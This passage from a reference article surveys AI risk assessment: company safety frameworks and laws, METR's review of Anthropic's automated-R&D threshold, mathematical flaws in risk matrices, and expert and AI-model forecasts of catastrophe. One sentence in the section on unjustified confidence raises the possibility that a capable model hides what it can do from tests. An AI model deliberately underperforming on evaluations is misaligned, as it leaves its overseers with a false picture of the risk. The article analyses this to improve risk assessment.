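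The method would vary with the hazard. For cyberattacks, which have a record of past incidents, assessors would estimate likelihood and severity and use a risk matrix or a distribution of possible losses. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they would write scenarios. The complete scenario would mark the top tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones. Assessors would use capability thresholds only where scenarios also fail. This nearly reverses the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend for the present, although Jonas Schuett worked on both proposals.

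Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer to each tier, so that a system near the boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurement is poor. Developers would classify a system before training, at intervals during training and after release, since a new way of getting past its safeguards could increase the risk from an unchanged model.

The proposal is preliminary and does not set the boundaries between tiers, which its contributors think the public and governments should choose. Using a matrix to sort systems into tiers would also introduce the matrix's own faults. The proposal makes clear that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%, even if every company stayed within its own limit.

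### The charge of unjustified confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a more basic criticism. It examines five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from 2023 to early 2025. The three wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves. Rogero also worked on the workbook method of Wisakanto and colleagues.

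They argue that a framework should produce an estimate of total risk, including the chance that the developer did not think of a dangerous ability, or thought of it but failed to detect it. None of the five frameworks did. Instead, they listed dangers that the companies could foresee and set thresholds for those, which in effect assumes that everything else is safe enough to ignore.

The best example Collman and colleagues give is persuasion. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat, but the same policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They point out that a poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

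Like Wisakanto and colleagues, they object to treating a test that finds nothing as proof that a model is harmless. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and its tests would miss that ability 30% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 7%. A framework that records the model as below the threshold treats that 7% as zero. The error could be worse for a more capable model, which may be better at hiding what it can do.

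Collman and colleagues would have companies publish their guesses for figures like the 20% and the 30%, even though nobody knows the true values. Companies would state the uncertainty so that others could criticise the guesses. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies would produce conveniently low numbers. But a company that publishes no number is still making a judgment about risk, and that judgment is harder for outsiders to challenge.

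The essay is less convincing about motives. It suggests that companies avoid honest estimates because the results would show that continued development is reckless. The competitive pressure it describes is real, but companies may also leave out the numbers because they don't know how to calculate them. The essay's criticism of the frameworks is sound under either explanation.

### What the laws ask for

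Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law addresses risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures specify severity but not probability. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table, an event with 51 deaths could have a risk level of 0 or 5, depending on its likelihood.

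A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could make companies keep their promises, but could also give them a reason to promise less, because a company that writes that it "may consider" pausing development, rather than promising to pause, can hardly break that commitment.

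New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and automated crime, and to report critical safety incidents. These duties are due to begin in January 2027.

The European Union comes closest to asking for both axes of a risk matrix, likelihood and severity. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code calls on them to trace how a model could lead to harm (risk modelling) and to judge how likely and severe that harm would be (risk estimation).

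The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement among experts on what qualifies. One developer could meet this duty with a risk matrix and another with a quantified scenario model, even if their results can't be compared.

### A threshold under outside review

A recent case at Anthropic shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) that the company set the threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development closely before it reached that point.

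Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included an updated version of this threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not believe AI had doubled its pace. It concluded that its models had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to check its risk report's section on automated R&D. METR spent 11 weeks on the work. It had access to test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and held about 15 interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it doubts Anthropic's separate conclusion that those models had not crossed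 the capability threshold, and thinks it plausible that they already had.

METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Both ranges include values above and below the threshold of 2. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but was also significantly uncertain about that.

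Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

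In the same November 5 statement, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish, within weeks, its own analysis of its speed of progress. The analysis would cover where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that contains the threshold, and would describe new safety and security measures.

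## Mathematical and experimental tests of risk matrices

A developer could use a risk matrix to meet the European duty to judge likelihood and severity, but the ratings are useful only if they put hazards in roughly the right order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argues that they often do not. The first two of his four criticisms are range compression (very different hazards share a rating) and rank reversal (the smaller hazard gets the higher rating). The third is that managers cannot spend a safety budget well by following the ratings. The fourth is that the categories are ambiguous, so users have to interpret them and may give opposite ratings to the same hazard.

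These criticisms apply even to accidents, unlike Cox and Brown's objection about intelligent attackers. The first two apply even when assessors know every likelihood and severity exactly.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox set out the minimum requirements for a risk matrix and worked out which matrices can meet them. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument, in which likelihood and severity each range from 0 to 1 and the true size of a risk is their product.

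Cox's first condition, weak consistency, requires every hazard in the top category to have a larger expected loss than every hazard in the bottom category. The invented hospital table in the first section fails this condition because it rates an 11% chance of a $2 million loss (an expected loss of $220,000) as High and a 0.9% chance of a $90 million loss (an expected loss of $810,000) as Low.

Weak consistency implies that a High cell can never share an edge with a Low cell. Suppose two such cells meet at a severity of 0.5, with the High cell on the right, and both cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.8. A hazard near the top of the Low cell might have a likelihood of 0.79 and a severity of 0.49, so its expected loss (likelihood times severity) is 0.39, while a hazard near the bottom of the High cell might have a likelihood of 0.41 and a severity of 0.51, so its expected loss is only 0.21. The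 same problem arises wherever High and Low cells share an edge, because lines of equal expected loss slope downwards while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical.

The bottom row and the left column cannot contain a High cell either, because they include hazards with almost no likelihood or almost no severity, whose expected loss is close to zero. A weakly consistent table therefore needs at least three categories.

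The second condition, betweenness, requires that a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise steadily pass through a middle category between Low and High. No two-by-two table can satisfy this condition.

The third condition, consistent colouring, would ideally give hazards with equal expected losses the same rating. Rectangular cells make this impossible, so Cox applies the condition only to the High and Low ratings. A cell must be High if it contains expected losses found in other High cells and none found in Low cells. The same rule applies to Low cells, with High and Low swapped.

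Together, the three conditions require every cell in the left column and the bottom row to be Low, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom can be High. With three colours, this allows exactly one three-by-three table, which has one High cell at the top right and three Medium cells, and exactly one four-by-four table, which has four High cells and five Medium cells.

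Many risk matrices in use break these rules. *Risk management*, an article in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Cox's colouring assumes that severity has a maximum, a limitation that matters for catastrophes. The worst column of the hospital table covers any loss over $100 million. Cox's scheme would rate the bottom cell of that column Low, but a 0.9% chance of a $50 billion loss would fall in that cell and has an expected loss of $450 million, far more than that of many hazards in the High cell. An analyst who applied the scheme to an open-ended severity scale would give the lowest rating to every disaster in the least likely band, however large.

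### Worse than chance

A matrix can meet the three conditions and still be imprecise. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It cannot rank two hazards in the same category, and it may put hazards from neighbouring categories in the wrong order. The share depends on the hazards, since a pair whose expected losses differ a millionfold is much easier to rank than a pair whose losses differ by half.

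The most serious form of this criticism concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain Cox's example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* A two-by-two matrix divides the likelihood and severity scales at 0.5. It rates a hazard High if both values are above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. The example assumes that likelihood and severity always add up to the same total, such as 0.75.

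A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated Low, and its expected loss is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated Medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Among hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as these do, every Medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every Low one. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless", because anyone who used it to choose between a Medium and a Low hazard would always choose wrongly, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

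Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices, because safety work has already made the worst events rare. AI risks probably follow it too, since AI-enabled fraud is common and mass-casualty attacks are not.

To see how much the problem matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues rated 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. They took most of the frequencies from tests of blood donors and judged the severities themselves. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The ratings showed clear range compression, with calculated risks in the Low category differing by a factor of a thousand, from 0.003 to 3 on their scale. But every infection rated Medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection rated Low.

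Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four hypothetical hazards, generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these Medium, although their risks (0.21 and 0.5) were lower than that of a real virus it rated Low (3). So negative correlation can make a matrix worse than chance but does not always do so. The test covered only twelve real infections, and none reached the two highest risk categories. Each band in the matrix also covered a factor of ten, which probably helped prevent reversals.

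### Errors in the workbook's table

The severity levels in the workbook from Wisakanto and colleagues go up to hundreds of millions of deaths, so errors in its table could matter a great deal. The calculations below are this reference's own. They take deaths as the only harm and use the workbook's published bands:

| Hazard | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths | 4,000 | 8 |
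| 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths | 70 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths | 5,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 20,000 chance of 1 billion deaths | 50,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 125 chance of 400 million deaths | 3.2 million | 7 |
| 1 in 1,250 chance of 400 million deaths | 320,000 | 6 |

The four hazards at level 7 show range compression, because the largest expected loss among them is more than 45,000 times the smallest. The table also has rank reversals. The chance of a billion deaths gets a lower level than the chance of 40,000 deaths, although its expected loss is 12.5 times as large. The hazard at level 6 has an expected loss over 4,500 times the smallest at level 7.

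The main cause is that a step up in severity usually raises the risk level by one, the same as a step up in likelihood, even though it raises expected loss by more. For the levels to follow expected loss, a step in severity would have to add roughly one and a half to two times as much as a step in likelihood.

Logarithmic bands, each a fixed multiple of the width of the one below, are still much better than bands of equal width. If an analyst divided the range from zero to eight billion deaths into five equal bands, one death and one billion deaths would fall in the same band. If instead every band on both axes covered a factor of ten and the risk level was the sum of the two scores, neighbouring levels could be in the wrong order only for hazards whose expected losses differed by less than a factor of ten. Levels two apart would always be in the right order. The workbook loses much of this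 advantage because its severity bands cover increasingly large factors.

A reversal can be reasonable, because expected loss is not the only sensible way to compare hazards. Many people would consider one disaster that kills 500 million people worse than 500 million separate deaths, since society might never recover from it, and a table can deliberately give severity extra weight for this reason. The workbook's table does so in places. It assigns level 6 to a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths and level 5 to an even chance of 600 deaths, although the expected losses are 5 and 300 deaths. But extra weight for severity cannot justify ranking a billion deaths below 40,000, because there the table gives severity less weight than expected loss would. It is hard to think of a sensible weighting that would justify both rankings.

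The table works better as a screen, which only has to separate hazards that need more study from those that do not. If the inputs are right, hazards four or more levels apart are always ranked correctly by expected deaths. A team that set aside everything at level 3 or below would discard no hazard with more than four expected deaths, except those with chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, for which the scale has no level. A team that studied only hazards at level 7 or above would miss the one in the last row of the table, which has 320,000 expected deaths. The workbook can therefore support a cautious first sort, but a difference of one level between two AI systems is weak evidence of which is more dangerous.

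### From ratings to spending

A company can't decide which safeguards to buy from a ranking of hazards alone, even a perfect one, because the decision depends on what each safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk. A risk matrix includes neither, and its bands can hide the reduction. Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. It prevents 2,500 expected deaths, but the workbook's risk level stays at 6. Another safeguard, which cuts the chance of a 700-death accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11, prevents about six expected deaths but lowers the level from 7 to 6. A manager whose target was to lower risk levels would buy the second safeguard.

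Because the report card shows only the highest level, it can also put two systems in the wrong order. A system whose only hazard is the one in the table's second row, with 70 expected deaths, would show level 7. A system with ten separate hazards like the one in the last row would show level 6, although its expected deaths would total 3.2 million. There is no rule for how many hazards at level 6 equal one at level 7. Vatanpour and colleagues note that an ISO standard lists this inability to add risks among the limitations of matrices in general.

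Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that working down a list of priorities can also fail when the benefits of safeguards are linked. Suppose a company can afford two of three safeguards. The top two on its list rely on the same detector, which has a 50% chance of working. The third relies on a different detector with the same chance. If the company buys the top two, there is a 50% chance that neither works. If it buys the first and third, that chance falls to 25%. A company that most wants to avoid a complete failure should therefore skip the second item, but it could not learn this from ranking the items separately. Cox recommends choosing safeguards as a set, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

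Defenders of matrices mostly accept this point and reply that matrices were never meant to allocate money. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, describes them as a way to sort a long list of risks and get people talking before they turn to cost-benefit analysis and other tools. If a risk is in the top ten, he argues, it needs attention whether it is third or fourth. In one of his examples, the matrix rates a leaking pipe in an office kitchen as Low, but the company should fix it anyway because a plumber is cheap.

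This is a good defence of a matrix used as one step in a longer process, but it is weaker where a rating leads directly to a decision, such as a rule that a company may release any model rated 5 or below. Talbot, who also promotes software for building matrices, says most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix in isolation. He believes this is rare but gives no data.

### Different readings of the same words

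Cox's last criticism concerns what people enter into the matrix. Many matrices describe likelihood in words, and the best experiments on such words come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood these terms as intended. They recruited 223 volunteers, mostly students, at the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two others saw a numerical range next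 to each term.

The researchers counted an answer as consistent if the whole range a person gave lay within the official one:

| Term | Consistent, no definitions | Consistent, definitions available |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% |

Definitions helped only a little. About half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%. People's best estimates were generally too close to the middle of the scale, and most people put some of the terms in the wrong order.

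Some of these errors may come from the wording of the sentences, because the researchers turned some into double negatives to balance the terms, such as that it is unlikely that cyclones will not become more intense. But the pattern for "very likely" does not depend on those sentences, and it also appeared in a much larger study. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) used 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, more than 11,000 people took part, and the vast majority read "very likely" as a probability of around 70%. Putting numbers next to the words doubled the share of consistent readings for the most extreme terms.

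The volunteers were members of the public reading someone else's forecasts, and trained assessors might do better. Still, the results cast doubt on Talbot's claim that independent teams will reach similar ratings if the definitions are clear, because most of the people who could look up the definitions still gave ranges that did not fit them. A scale that runs from "low" to "very high", like the one in Cohere's framework, is more prone to this problem than the scale in Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook, which defines each level by a range of odds. Assessors using the workbook know what each level means, but the odds are still difficult to estimate.

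People may also avoid the ends of a scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. When answers cluster like this, a table with five rows has little more resolution than one with two.

Severity can be ambiguous even when all the numbers are clear, because most hazards have several possible outcomes and an assessor has to choose which to enter in the matrix. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe how this can go wrong in weather forecasting. Suppose forecasters issue a warning only if at least one category of rain has a 10% chance or more. One forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. Another gives moderate rain an 11% chance and rules out anything worse. Only the second leads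 to a warning, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including an 18% chance of severe or extreme rain.

To fix this, Taggart and Wilke propose using nested categories (moderate or worse, severe or worse, extreme), rating the likelihood of each, and issuing the highest resulting warning. The first forecast would then give a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse and lead to a warning. An AI developer could do the same by estimating the chance of at least 20 deaths, at least 700, and so on. Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score forecasters against the weather that follows, but this would be much harder to do for catastrophes that have never happened.

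### Decisions made with a matrix

Cox observed in 2008 that little research had checked whether matrices improve decisions. The best evidence since then comes from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. The likelihood bands grew by a factor of five at each step, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

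In the first experiment, people who used a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of the 18 questions correctly. People who read the same information in a short paragraph averaged 7.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who used a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner averaged 7.75, slightly better than those who read the text.

The labels made a much bigger difference. In the second experiment, people who saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 scored 7.6 on average, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.4. Both groups had read that each level was five times the one before, but those who saw 1 to 5 apparently forgot or ignored it. The second group still scored higher when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer just by reading that group's labels.

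Most of the participants were not risk professionals, and a matrix with one or two entries doesn't test how well matrices sort a long list, which is their main use. But experts also struggle with logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales. The logarithmic bands that reduce a matrix's mathematical errors therefore make it easier to misread. A manager could easily take a 7 in the workbook to be only slightly worse than a 6.

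Colour may also mislead people. The Winton Centre in Cambridge, where Sutherland and colleagues did their research, found in separate experiments that coloured cells biased people's choices, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. The centre recommends leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

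## Expert surveys as a source of likelihood and severity ratings

Even a well-designed matrix depends on likelihood and severity ratings. For AI hazards with no record of harm, these usually come from experts, whose estimates vary widely. One recent survey puts the chance of catastrophe from a single type of AI risk above 20% within five years. Another puts the chance of any AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Most of this gap comes from the surveys' different definitions of catastrophe.

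### The Delphi method and the MIT study

The Delphi method collects expert judgments in several anonymous rounds. Experts give ratings and reasons, see how the others answered, and may then revise their own answers. They do not have to agree. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and reading other people's reasons helps them notice when they have misunderstood a definition.

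*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 types of AI risk. The study, led by MIT FutureTech, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

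For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
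| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their current practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

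| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk's average fell below 5%. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and the improvement can't be read as the effect of any particular safeguard. The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar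 experts, but not how far such experts might be from the truth.

Combining the 18 figures into one would be a mistake because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers makes several of the other risks worse. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

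The ranking is also weak because the five risks in the table have average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and different groups of specialists rated them. The average also treats the levels as evenly spaced, which again produces range compression. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people has an average severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing no harm or killing millions.

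### A panel with much lower figures

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues described the project in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

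The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the experts' forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. Their median forecast for the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant then, and 1% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. For 2050, the figures are 1% and 5%.

### Where the gap comes from

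Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times the death toll that counted as catastrophic in the MIT study. The panel's other answers show how much the severity threshold can affect a probability estimate. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance of 16% by 2031. That is about 50 times the panel's figure for the larger event, which had a deadline only a year earlier.

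This suggests that the definition of catastrophe explains most but not all of the gap. The MIT figure of 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks, and the top level requires a million deaths rather than 50, so one would expect the figure to be well below 16%.

Part of the remaining difference may arise because the MIT scale also counted harms without deaths, such as a total surveillance state, as catastrophic, while the panel's question about the smaller event counted only deaths and damage. The financial threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five such years would exceed the $100 billion threshold, although AI would be responsible for only some of the losses. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year.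 Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result without these details, as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

Ratings also depend on the scenario. The business-as-usual scenario rules out new safeguards, while the panel's overall forecast allows for the safeguards people expect. In the MIT study, adding mitigations cut the figure for dangerous capabilities by a factor of 1.8.

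The format of the question could have a much larger effect. An expert with no idea how severe a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. An expert who uses only whole points cannot enter a chance between zero and 1%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives an extreme example from an earlier survey by the institute. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

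An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of this effect but thought it would be smaller for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the employee also noted that there has been little research on forecasts of very low probabilities.

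The choice of experts probably raised the MIT figures. Saeri and colleagues looked for specialists in AI risk and let people nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that respondents may be more worried than other experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about them. The survey cannot show which group judges the risks more accurately.

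Finally, the MIT study reports means and the panel reports medians. Four members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The median is 11% and the mean is 18%, while the group used the geometric mean, 15%. The choice matters more when a minority is very worried. If seven experts say 1% and three say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 15.7%. The median describes a typical expert, while the mean suits a decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right.

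Saeri and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic harm, so the difference between mean and median could be large. Their data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians. Separating the effects of format and choice of experts would require an experiment, such as randomly giving half of one panel the MIT question and the other half the institute's.

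### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began to publish forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models, initially OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

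For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population, the models' forecasts were higher than those of the panel's experts:

| Catastrophe | Panel experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, September 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

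For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). A few weeks later, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. With only four forecasts, changing one can noticeably move the median. The models are also less independent than four separate experts, because they can access the same web pages, possibly including the panel's own results.

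### How accurate are the forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for AIRO on how well AI systems answer ordinary forecasting questions. It tests them with ForecastBench, which includes questions about share prices, economic data and world events. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026, the performance of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance.

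*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It points out that the superforecasters tested mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do better in teams. It also notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices shown to it, so the model may largely have copied them. The objection that the comparison is old became weaker in September, when two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a live contest between people and machines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

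AI systems are now clearly very good at ordinary forecasting questions, but AIRO asks them about events that are decades away or depend on some condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute had found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. AIRO's results include a conditional estimate that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 if AI capabilities grow faster than expected. The models' success on ordinary questions is therefore weak support for this figure.

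People and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The experts' forecasts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' remained too low.

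In 2022, the institute began a larger test by asking 169 people about long-term risks and near-term events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so there is some reason to consider the panel's forecasts for rapid progress (1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050) alongside its overall figures.

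Nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe in the same way, because there is no record of such events to check them against. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because people can check them and they may help in judging larger ones. They would help most if large disasters had the same causes as small ones, but a good forecast of losses from fraud is weak evidence about the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

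*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI rest on neither comparable past events nor a tested theory, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look more reliable than it is. One of the essay's two writers advises the institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable, because the essay objects to numbers for extinction, not to forecasting in general.

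The objection applies less to the reasons experts give. Both optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel thought that faster AI progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before 10% of the population died, so policymakers can watch how governments respond to the first serious AI disasters. The panel also expected the smaller disasters to come mostly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, so assessors can look for scenarios in those areas.

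### From a survey to a cell
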